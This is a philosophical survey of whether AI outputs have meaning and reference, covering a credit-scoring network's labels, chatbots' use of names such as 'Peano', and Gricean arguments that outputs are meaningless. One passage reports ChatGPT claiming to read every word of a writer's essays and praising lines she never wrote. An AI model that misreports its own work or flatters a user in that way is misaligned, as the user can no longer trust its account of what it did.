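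Cappelen and Dever develop this idea using mental files, a framework associated with the philosopher François Recanati. A mental file is a store of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. The file's subject depends on how the information got there, for example by sight or hearsay, not on whether the information is correct. The numbers SmartCredit receives for Lucie look like a candidate for such a file, since they come from her finances and accounts. But SmartCredit doesn't open the file, decide what to put in it or wonder whether it has confused two people. Cappelen and Dever therefore have to abstract here too, keeping the link between the information and its source but dropping much of the human psychology.

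A file can have more than one source. Lucie's social media accounts, for example, may contain posts by her brother. Gareth Evans, a philosopher who criticised Kripke's account in 1973, held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. He thought dominance depended on more than the amount of information from each source. Information spread over a person's whole life could matter more than a lot of detail about one part of it, and so could the speakers' reason for being interested in that person.

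Cappelen and Dever discuss Evans's case of "Turnip", the nickname of a young man who leaves his village in the Scottish Highlands. Some fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit. The few old villagers who remember the young man wrongly believe that he has returned, so they call the hermit "Turnip", and younger villagers pick up the name without knowing its history. If the old villagers discovered their mistake, they would say that the hermit wasn't Turnip after all. But once they have died, nearly everything the remaining villagers associate with the name comes from the hermit, and Evans held that the name could by then refer to him. On Kripke's simple account, it still refers to the young man, because the chain of uses leads back to him.

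Evans also used a real case, the name "Madagascar". It once named part of the African mainland, and came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood it, although he intended to follow the existing use. Michaelson calls such reference switching perhaps the best-known worry about the causal theory, and defends a version that allows for it. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the 16th century, and explains how the case differs from one of Kripke's by distinguishing two kinds of belief and intention. Roughly, a person may intend to talk about this very island, or about whatever others call "Madagascar". SmartCredit has neither intention, so if that distinction is what matters, we can't tell from the network's own workings whether the reference has shifted.

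Similarly, suppose the bank holds 60 months of entries about Lucie and then, through a mix-up, starts adding a different Lucie's entries to the same record. If dominance depended only on the number of entries, the record would come to be about the second woman in the 61st month of the mix-up. If recent entries counted for more, this would happen sooner. Now suppose the first Lucie applies for a mortgage and the bank turns her down because of this record. It seems much more natural to say that the score is about her but rests largely on someone else's data. The bank ran the network to decide on her application, and this seems to matter more than the source of most of the data. Evans's remark about the speakers' reason for being interested allows this answer, although the interest here is the bank's rather than the network's.

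Evans's proposal has other critics. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that it gives unintuitive results when the information has the wrong causal source and when it faces the qua-problem. For SmartCredit, the qua-problem is that the same payments come from Lucie, her household and her bank account, so we need some reason to say that the score is about Lucie. Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's work as a whole needs major modification to be consistent, because Evans agreed that it is easy to become able to refer to someone by name but set a higher standard for being able to think about them. A record that came from Lucie may be enough to make the output about her on the easy standard, but on the higher one SmartCredit would have to know in some sense which person she is, and nothing in the bank's description of the network suggests that it does.

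### Objections to abstracting from the human case

Some critics object to the approach rather than to particular verdicts. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that we need AI to show that theories of content are too closely tied to humans. Philosophers already had Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, who comes into existence by chance. If thoughts get their content from evolution, Swampman's have none, which is hard to believe of something so much like us. Eklund points out that the appearance of content is easier to explain away with AI, since it may merely be convenient to treat a program's outputs as having content.

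Cappelen and Dever accept the Swampman example, according to Eklund, and it may be a problem for explaining content by training as well as by evolution. Imagine a network whose random weights happen to match SmartCredit's. It would give Lucie the same verdict, but because it has no training history, its outputs have no content on the theory as stated. This is perhaps easier to accept for a credit scorer than for a thinking creature. The bank's use of the network might soon give its outputs content, but then something other than training would be fixing that content.

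Eklund also objects to Cappelen and Dever's view of how theories of content relate to one another. If one theory is right for humans and another for machines, we can ask what makes each of them right, and then ask the same about that answer. Cappelen and Dever accept this "endless hierarchy of theorizing". Eklund thinks something has gone wrong, and suggests a single general theory covering all languages, with narrower theories for particular ones. The abstracted version of Kripke's account could fit Eklund's proposal quite well. It would be the general theory, or part of it, and naming a baby and training a credit scorer would be two ways of satisfying it. We would still need to work out which features of the human case belong to the general theory and which are specific to humans.

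Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe abstraction as only one response to the finding that parts of human-centred theories are ill-suited to AI. Reviewing their book in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant says it offers "high-level, framework observations" about how an account of AI content should proceed. That seems right about the training theory, since the bank could accept all of it and still not know whether "high risk" is true of a reliable renter. Mahant identifies the book's "essential premise" as the claim that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) don't trust this appearance. They argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, and that deferring to other speakers' use of a word is no substitute for having them.

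## Content inherited from human language: whether a chatbot's words refer

SmartCredit's label needed something in its training to connect it with a property. A language model, by contrast, is trained on words that people already use. The name "Peano", for example, already refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If a chatbot's use of the name can inherit that connection from other people's uses, nobody has to establish it again.

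### The ants and Luke

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts an example of Putnam's to compare two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends those words in a text message. Luke has said something about Peano, although it is false because Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing about anybody.

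Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Suppose he first heard of Peano from one short sentence, which credited Peano with the proof. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His message is still about Peano. Luke doesn't even need to be able to pick out Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano", as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, following Kripke. If both men had gone by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later, Luke would still be writing about Peano.

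Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. They apply this to a common argument that a language model's words can't refer, because the model receives only strings of symbols and the shape of a word doesn't determine what it stands for. On this view, a model that has never tasted an apple can't use "apple" to refer to apples. Luke's case suggests that such experience isn't necessary. People wrote the training text to talk about things, so its words have histories, and a word's history can fix its reference even if the user has no access to that history. The question is therefore whether the model belongs to the community, since if it does, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

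Mandelkern and Linzen count a chatbot's ordinary conversation as initial evidence that it belongs to the linguistic community, but they don't claim to settle the question. They leave open whether members must also have some implicit intention to follow the community's usage. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably accept him as a speaker. The case is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to perceive what he talks about, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots because Izzy is a human being who wants to leave the chamber.

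Apart from membership in the community, Luke and the ants differ in that earlier uses of "Peano" influenced his words but not their trail, which resembles the sentence by accident. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives the example of a page about Shakespeare that comes loose from a book and blows into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier belongs to no community and nobody meant to copy anything. If that is right, words can refer even when no member of a community produces them, provided they depend in the right way on earlier words.

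### Deference

Speakers also rely on other people by deferring to experts. Putnam can't tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" still applies to elms, partly because of the word's history and partly because he uses it for whatever the experts on trees use it for. Deference lets a community divide up the work of knowing what its words apply to, and most speakers do very little of that work.

It isn't obvious that a language model defers to anyone. Its training text includes usage from botanists and from people who confuse the two trees, and next-word prediction rewards the model for imitating both. Training on answers that experts have corrected looks more like deference. But a chatbot that gives way whenever a user contradicts it isn't deferring to expertise, since the user may know less about trees than the people who wrote the training text. Whether the model defers may not matter much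 if the history of "elm" is enough by itself to fix what the word refers to. But history doesn't always determine a single referent. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of some of its words indeterminate. "Football", for instance, refers to different games in London and Chicago. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

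### Whether training passes reference on

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so lack the intention to follow earlier speakers that Kripke required, but argues that the names they produce still refer. Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so Koch thinks that a later use requires only that the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently. A system that can't decide anything meets this condition trivially. Learning a name also requires a mechanism that keeps the learner's future uses in line with earlier ones. In people, this mechanism is an intention. In a language model, according to Koch, it is the design of the training, which adjusts the model until its use of words matches the usage in its training texts. Koch grants that engineers could build a system that departs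 from human usage, but they don't.

Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, which Kripke treated in much the same way. The argument also covers social terms such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball), if what they apply to depends on similarity to certain examples. Together these words make up a large part of the vocabulary, though they don't include words like "if" and "very".

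*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, denies that any chain connects a chatbot's names to the names in its training text. It argues that people's posts serve only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone who counted the occurrences of "and" in Kant's books would be using them as data in the same way, and Kant's meaning would not affect the count. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works. That description is poor evidence by itself, since a chatbot mostly repeats what people have published about such systems, but the first stage of training does reward next-word prediction.

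Still, describing the mechanism may not settle whether it passes reference on. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, yet its copies have the same content as the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the low-level process doesn't matter as long as it reliably preserves the right higher-level features. Counting how often "and" appears in Kant's writing loses nearly all the information about whom he was discussing. A trained model retains enough information to answer separate questions about Peano and Gödel, which makes it a much better candidate for a link in a chain that passes reference on.

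Although it rejects the chain, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. On this view, its words get their reference from that design. Similarly, a thermostat has no intentions, but its reading of 70.3 °F can be true because the display is meant to show the temperature. A bank's automatic message to "Samuel" may likewise be for a father rather than the son who shares his name and email account, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

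One difficulty is that designers with different aims could build the same model. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure how probable sentences are and another building the same model as a chatbot, and find it odd that only the chatbot's text should have meaning. The designers' aim of making the answers true also seems too general to determine by itself whom "Peano" stands for, and they may never have heard of him. The thermostat's sensor connects its display with a particular room. If anything connects the chatbot's "Peano" with Peano, it is presumably the texts it was trained on, and the essay accepts that it matters that people wrote them and meant something by them.

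### Theories of words and theories of thoughts

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of this debate has used the wrong kind of theory. A mental metasemantics explains how a thought, memory or perception comes to be about something, and a linguistic metasemantics explains this for words and people's uses of them. Philosophers have often tested language models against mental theories, and Grindrod agrees that a model trained only to predict text probably fails those tests. But its outputs may still have meaning. Someone who uses a word follows an existing convention, which may require less than setting one up. Perhaps the first speakers had to intend their words to mean something, but later speakers need not form such an intention each time.

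To show how this could work, Grindrod uses Evans's later account of names, which distinguishes producers from consumers. Producers can recognise the bearer of a name and add to what the community knows about it, while consumers only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to Aristotle in the full sense. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored the information that goes with a name, since they can rephrase it and answer questions about it, but that information exists only because people dealt with the named things themselves.

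On this proposal, the sceptics are partly right, since the chatbot's words depend on people who have the contact with the world that it lacks. The proposal fits text-only models best, because a system that can recognise a bridge in a user's photograph has at least part of what Evans expected of a producer. Evans also held that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod's version leaves out this intention, so it needs another way to deal with such names.

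### Names with more than one bearer

"Tom Jones" is the name of a Welsh singer, of the man who wrote the words for the musical *The Fantasticks*, and of the foundling in Henry Fielding's novel. If a friend says that Tom Jones was a genius, we can ask which one she meant. With a chatbot, we can often tell from the conversation. If a user asks whether Tom Jones performed in Las Vegas, the reply is presumably about the singer. A causal theory can accept this, because the user's question helped cause the reply.

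But suppose a user asks only for a short biography of Tom Jones, and the chatbot writes that he sang "It's Not Unusual" and wrote the words for *The Fantasticks*. Which claim is false depends on whether the biography is about the singer or the lyricist of that name. A student who had confused the two men could usually say which one she meant to write about. The chatbot's use of the name traces back to both men, and perhaps nothing makes the biography about one rather than the other.

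Grindrod leaves this problem for further work, but mentions Michaelson's view that later events can help determine what an earlier use of a name referred to. On this view, if the user goes on to ask about the singer's concerts and the conversation stays on him, the biography was about him all along. This would settle some cases, but not those where nobody follows up on the text.

### Names the model makes up

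Lederman and Mahowald ask how far a language model's words can inherit their meaning from human language. They examine the idea, proposed by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. On this view, it passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or aims of its own, so its words can refer only derivatively, as the words on a photocopy do.

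A program can inherit meaning from human text and still produce new sentences. Suppose it takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with another name from its data. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might make "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but has a clear meaning, even if nobody has written it before. The name and the form of the sentence come from different sources. Now suppose a program draws single words at random. Each "Shakespeare" it prints may refer to the poet, because the program copies the word from a text about him. But if it happens to print a whole sentence, the words are next to each other by accident, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence says nothing. So an output can contain words that refer without saying anything. They think language models' outputs do say something, because the models are sensitive to whether their training text makes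 sense and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them under the invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so there was no earlier reference to inherit.

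Perhaps the name gets its reference from people at some other stage. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it comes from those who rated the model's answers during training, because they expect that a model without such training could tell a similar story. The problem of the two teams arises if the reference comes from the designers' intentions. The user may have intended the new name to stand for whoever the story describes, but they think the name would still refer if a random generator had produced the same prompt. They consider readers the most promising source, though this account would have to explain why a reader can't also give meaning to words the wind has written in sand.

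They suggest the simpler explanation that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds this view at all plausible should therefore count new names as some evidence that language models have intentions.

The name may still get its reference from human language. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, as the astronomer could with Neptune, and the words in the description already refer. But the description of Marion Starlight doesn't quite fit Robespierre. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès wrote the best-known pamphlet on the third estate, and he outlived the Revolution by decades. If the name stands for whoever fits every detail, it may stand for nobody. Evans's idea of a dominant source works better, since most of the details seem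 to come from texts about Robespierre. The new name's reference would then be derivative, because the information attached to the name comes from what people wrote about him.

This doesn't help with Lederman and Mahowald's other example, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. No earlier text was about those parts. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and didn't test it, but models now do something similar whenever they name a function in a program and later call it by that name. The rules of the programming language settle what the name stands for, whether or not the model intends anything. English also has ways of introducing names, such as "call the left tower Bim", and a model could inherit this practice along with the words. But such a sentence may not name anything if nobody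 means it.

### Whether a history is enough

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference, but objects that history alone makes reference look "too thin", like a line from an output back through the training text to a person and then to an object. Such a line doesn't explain how a model uses "Paris" for the French capital in one conversation and for a town in Texas in another. Rhee proposes that reference consists in a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to use an expression. Someone with a good profile for "Paris" can tell the city from other places, draw inferences about it, recognise corrections and stay on the subject in conversation. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A model has only the traces that such profiles leave in text, which training spreads over many of its weights, so Rhee credits it with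 at most a derivative kind of reference.

A profile can't replace the history of a name in determining whom the name refers to. Luke has hardly any profile for Peano, and what little he has fits Gödel better, yet his message is as much about Peano as a biographer's book would be. This suggests that reference doesn't come in degrees, even though profiles can be richer or poorer. A profile may still help to explain how a system selects the right Paris, or the right Tom Jones, when the name's history includes more than one.

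Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats answerability, rather than reference, as a matter of degree. An output is more answerable the more a mismatch with the facts could affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Reynolds doesn't dispute that a model's words refer. If a laboratory writes "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" based on a calibrated instrument and keeps proper logs, a mistake has many chances to come to light. If a text-only model writes the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports, a mistake has very few, even though the sentence's truth condition is the same.

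A model can inherit some answerability from corrections that people made before its training. A new mismatch between its answers and the facts can affect what it says only through a live connection, such as a search tool, a sensor or a test of the code it has written. Answerability seems to come in degrees more readily than reference does. Luke's message is entirely about Peano, but the facts about Peano don't influence it until somebody from his logic class writes back.

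## The argument that outputs mean nothing without a speaker's intentions

When Luke sent his message about Peano, he presumably wanted somebody to believe it. The philosopher Paul Grice thought that meaning starts with intentions of this kind. In his 1957 article "Meaning", he compared two ways of letting Mr X know that his wife is too familiar with Mr Y. Mr X would draw the same conclusion from a photograph of the pair whether someone showed it to him or he found it by accident. A drawing would persuade him only if he realised that the person showing it was trying to tell him something. According to Grice, only the person who shows the drawing means something by it.

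Grice's account explains speaker meaning, which is what a person means by an utterance on a given occasion. The speaker intends to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief. She also intends the audience to recognise this intention, and their recognition to help produce the effect. Grice hoped to explain the meanings of words and sentences in terms of what speakers mean by them. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe how later philosophers held that intentions also determine other things, such as which word a person has uttered and what her "that" or "there" refers to.

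Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this tradition to argue that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning at all:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions, such as the intention to use "bat" for the animal.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket or baseball bat for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. On their interpretation her sentence is true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give this example, expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what she said seems to depend more on which kind of bat she had in mind than on how her audience would reasonably understand her.

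Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we would normally take "she" to be Maya. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to recognise people at a distance, we may take "she" to be Sita. In "Malik is quite tall", the word "tall" needs a standard of comparison. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, the sentence is true relative to other boys his age but false relative to people in general.

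In each case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention selects the reading, so if a language model produces the same sentence without any such intention, it hasn't said anything. They make an exception for a model that takes its standard for "tall" from the user's prompt. This exception may apply more widely than it first appears, because chatbots nearly always write in response to a prompt. If a user asks which mammals can fly, the question seems to narrow down "bat" in the reply about as well as a question about five-year-olds narrows down "tall".

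### From ambiguous words to all words

Even if a speaker's intentions have to settle what an ambiguous word like "bat" means, an unambiguous word like "giraffe" could perhaps have a meaning without them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. A written word is only a row of marks, and David Lewis pointed out that the same marks would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. A community's conventions give the marks their usual meaning, but these conventions are arbitrary and vary from place to place, so something has to determine which ones apply to a particular utterance. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's luggage space in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking.

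To use a word with its conventional meaning, Sita must intend to express something and also have some belief about what the word means in the language and how others will take it. She can't use the sentence about a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they would understand her. Since every word belongs to some language, these requirements would apply to "giraffe" as much as to "boot".

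This step seems weaker than the examples it builds on. The same marks could belong to many possible languages, so something must connect them with English, but it doesn't follow that only their producer's intention could do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that a photocopy of a book has a meaning, because the copier preserves what the author wrote. A text can therefore have meaning even if its producer had no intentions, as long as it gets that meaning from somebody who did. The dispute is then about whether a language model preserves enough of what people meant.

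### Why a model might lack the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the intentions and the beliefs about conventions that a speaker needs can be implicit. A person can have them without being able to state them or having the concept of a convention, so even a four-year-old asking for juice could have them. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment. If a belief containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", this connection between the belief and her words is her implicit intention to talk about the animal.

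Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models have nothing of this kind. A model receives numbers instead of words, because a program first splits the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters such as "Ja", "ck" and "son", and replaces each with a number. The model then works on vectors, or lists of numbers, that stand for these tokens. Engineers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates which kind of data they came from. They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector in both of its senses.

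In this argument, Sita and a model each answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita understands the question, remembers which train stops near the university and says so because she believes it. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sita may choose among several wordings that all express the same belief, but the tokens the model chooses among don't express a shared belief.

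The contrast relies on describing Sita in terms of beliefs and the model in terms of arithmetic. If we described Sita as a mass of nerve cells, her memory of the train would be just as hard to find. The argument's point about the random choice of tokens is stronger. People are not usually thought to speak that way, and it can lead a model to give contradictory answers to the same question.

### The replies to externalists and internalists

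Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that a speaker can use a name without knowing much about its bearer, but like Kripke, they still require an intention. They don't think a general intention to take part in the community's practice would be enough, since it wouldn't settle which sense of "bat" the speaker was using.

They also argue against the idea that a name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the information behind it. Millions of people are called Muhammad. They object that if a famous boxer is the dominant source of the training data for that name, it will refer to him even when a model gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score. But as with Lucie's score, a causal theorist can give the customer's own records more weight than old articles about boxing.

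In another argument about the photocopier comparison, Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose that the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had left behind text with the same statistical patterns. The model would have learned the same weights and would produce the same outputs. They conclude that it responds only to the patterns and not to whether the text makes sense. An externalist can treat this like the case of the bank's and the factory's classifiers, and say that the outputs have different contents, rather than none, because their histories differ.

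Some internalists think that a word can get its meaning from its role in reasoning. Their best example is "and". Anyone who accepts two sentences may join them with "and", and anyone who accepts the joined sentence may infer each part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model may follow these rules, but an electronic AND gate has the same pattern, with voltages in place of sentences. They conclude that the model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings it joins are true or false. This is a fair point about the rules, but it gives no new reason to doubt that the strings are true or false. They rely on their earlier argument for that.

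### Ersatz meaning

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves get the average height of a five-year-old boy from ChatGPT. They argue that readers supply the meaning. If Sita sees a trail like the one the ants left at the picnic, she will automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call a meaning that depends on this pretence an ersatz meaning.

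Ersatz meanings can be useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about which sense "bat" has in this reply. But the reply is relevant to the question only if "bat" means the animal, and it is obviously false if "bat" means the piece of sports equipment. A reader who wants to learn something does best to take "bat" to mean the animal, and may come to know that bats fly.

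The explanation accounts for how readers choose an interpretation better than it accounts for why that interpretation is so often true. The ants' trail would be a very unreliable source of facts about mammals. Presumably the chatbot is more reliable because people wrote truthfully about bats and training preserved much of what they wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this as a fact about statistical patterns, but those patterns would then preserve much of the information that the original sentences conveyed.

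In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that users aren't pretending that a chatbot's outputs have meaning. Children who pretend that a stick is a sword can decide that it is now a horse, but nobody can decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on a chatbot's screen is a question about Hitchcock films, or is about the 1400s. This is a good objection to calling the attribution of meaning a game, but a weaker one to the idea that people attribute meaning out of habit. A habit can be just as rigid as a judgement, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita's reading of the trail as automatic.

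### Meaning without the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić accept that today's chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Training rewards a chatbot for text that raters prefer, and that text need not express any particular claim. But they reject the first premise, that words mean something only if the speaker has such intentions, and they reject it for people too.

Stone and Stojnić begin with what critics say about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. To call this false, we have to suppose that the output said something. A defender of ersatz meaning could answer that the output is false only on the meaning Guinzburg gave it. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and they worry that the same treatment would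 make much of what people say an illusion too.

Slips of the tongue are better evidence. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may come out with "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to say "rats", yet the word has its ordinary meaning, so her sentence is false. According to Stone and Stojnić, a largely automatic process selects an item from the speaker's mental store of words, and that item determines which word she has uttered. The item's history then connects it with its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point out that the speaker still intended to speak English, but the slip does count against their claim that a specific intention has to settle each word.

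The slip also changes how we should understand Sita's mistake about the bat. Her intention and the item she selected both concerned the animal, so we can't tell from that case which of them made her sentence false. When the two differ, as in the slip, the selected item seems to determine whether the sentence is true.

Stone and Stojnić use rules of language to explain what pronouns refer to. The linguist Andrew Kehler gives the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to feel that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even though "her" would fit Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić explain this by a rule that, in a comparison of this form, an object pronoun refers to the object of the earlier clause. If the speaker's intentions determined what "her" refers to, readers could take it to mean Thatcher.

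This doesn't fully resolve the red glasses case. Stone and Stojnić accept that "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz is reacting to Phil, "him" is Phil, and if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did, "him" is Stanley. Their rules determine who "him" is once we know how the two halves of the sentence are related, but something still has to select that relation. Presumably they would again appeal to the process that produced the sentence. In that case, whether a chatbot's pronoun has a definite reference depends on whether a comparable selection happens inside the chatbot.

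In their view, a chatbot can produce meaningful sentences without taking part in our conventions. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. They also doubt the proposal in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that designers can supply the missing intentions. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Guinzburg, no designer had decided that the phrase should refer to her essays.

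In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp rejects the first premise but keeps more of the difference between people and machines. She uses a distinction that David Kaplan drew in 1989. On a subjectivist view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On a consumerist view, they get it from the language, whatever the producer has in mind. Pepp holds that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a language model's text has only the consumerist kind, which, on this account, those who call the text's meaning an illusion have overlooked. In *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, Pepp (2016) had separated the claim that a name refers to whatever the speaker is thinking of from the claim that the speaker must be able to identify it. If a model thinks of nobody, the names it produces would have to refer in some other way, and *Reference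 without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) starts from similar arguments by Kripke and Keith Donnellan against description theories of reference.

Consumerist meaning answers the general argument about conventions fairly directly, since the language supplies the meaning of "giraffe". It doesn't by itself settle the meaning of "bat", because English has two words with that spelling, and a producer who consumes one rather than the other must somehow have selected it.

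### The case for crediting models with intentions

Cappelen and Dever reject the second premise. They start from what they regard as plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers when we ask it for the capital of France. They then argue that anything that answers questions performs actions, and that anything that performs actions has intentions. They also infer knowledge from correct answers, and belief from knowledge. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

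Cappelen and Dever present this as an argument from evidence. They claim that answering a question is a strong sign of having intentions, as a knife in someone's hand beside a corpse is a sign of guilt. They don't claim that answering consists in having intentions, so a thought experiment about a mindless system that behaves just like us would show only that the evidence can mislead, which we already knew.

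The argument depends on how reliable the observations are. Cappelen and Dever think that people are right well over 99 per cent of the time about whether something has a mind, since they hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker. They admit that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, may have briefly fooled a few people, but say that longer conversation soon exposes such programs. Success with ordinary objects and people is weak evidence that we can judge systems trained on human text to write as people do. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we might be detecting people rather than minds, and reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But those creatures have thoughts because the writers who invented them say so, so these cases don't test our ability to detect minds.

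A chatbot also may not "answer" in the sense that requires an action. Stone and Stojnić point out that people say a search or a blood test "found" something without crediting it with a purpose. They also complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

### A state that selects one sense of "bat"

An implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, could supply such an explanation. Their definition requires only an internal representation that leads to the right behaviour, which is much less than Grice required. If something inside a model selects the animal sense of "bat" and guides what the model writes, it might qualify.

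Their claim that "bat" always gets the same vector is true only at the network's first step, where the program looks up each token in a fixed table. A mechanism called attention then adds information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" soon differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces such differences for "racket". The model's predictions improve if its vectors for the word differ, with some making "serve" and "tennis" more likely and others "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 of BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words, as evidence that models distinguish word senses.

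Those studies are mostly about how a model processes words it is given. A chatbot also processes each token it produces. If its states distinguished the two senses of "bat" only after it had printed the word, this would look more like a hearer's interpretation than a speaker's intention. Researchers would need to find the difference in the model's states before the word appears, and then change the state to see how this affects the output.

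Suppose a chatbot is asked to write an English sentence about something stuck in a window and then translate it into French. It writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and translates "bat" as *chauve-souris*, the animal, rather than *batte*, the sports equipment, although nothing in the prompt favours either. Researchers run it again, replacing its internal state just before "bat" with one from a text about cricket. If the English stays the same and the French changes to *batte*, the state probably selects the sense of "bat". The researchers would also want the same replacement to change other answers, such as whether the thing in the window can fly, because if only the French word changed, they might have found a habit of translation. They would want unrelated replacements to leave the sense unchanged.

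A positive result would mean that there is a fact about which sense the chatbot had selected, which is much of what the argument's own examples require. In other cases the researchers might find that the chatbot had selected no sense. Those outputs might then have no single meaning, but that would not show that every output is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that the state merely separates two patterns of text, and that nothing makes either pattern about animals. They make the same point about vectors in general, which allow many interpretations. But the activity of Sita's nerve cells also allows many interpretations. Their argument assumes that her concept is about flying mammals and uses it to explain what her word means. Her intention can give the word "bat" the concept's content, but it can't explain how the concept got that content. If the content comes from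 the way she acquired the concept, partly from other people's talk of bats, a model may have acquired its state in a similar enough way. If it comes from seeing bats and ducking when they fly past, a model trained only on text has done neither.

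## Content fixed by function: what a state was selected to do

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain content by function. Roughly, a state represents the condition that explains why producing and using such states worked well enough for the system to keep doing it. For example, ducking helps only when something, such as a bat, is approaching, so a state that triggers ducking would represent that something is approaching. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published versions in 1984, and Nicholas Shea's 2018 version is one of the most influential recent ones.

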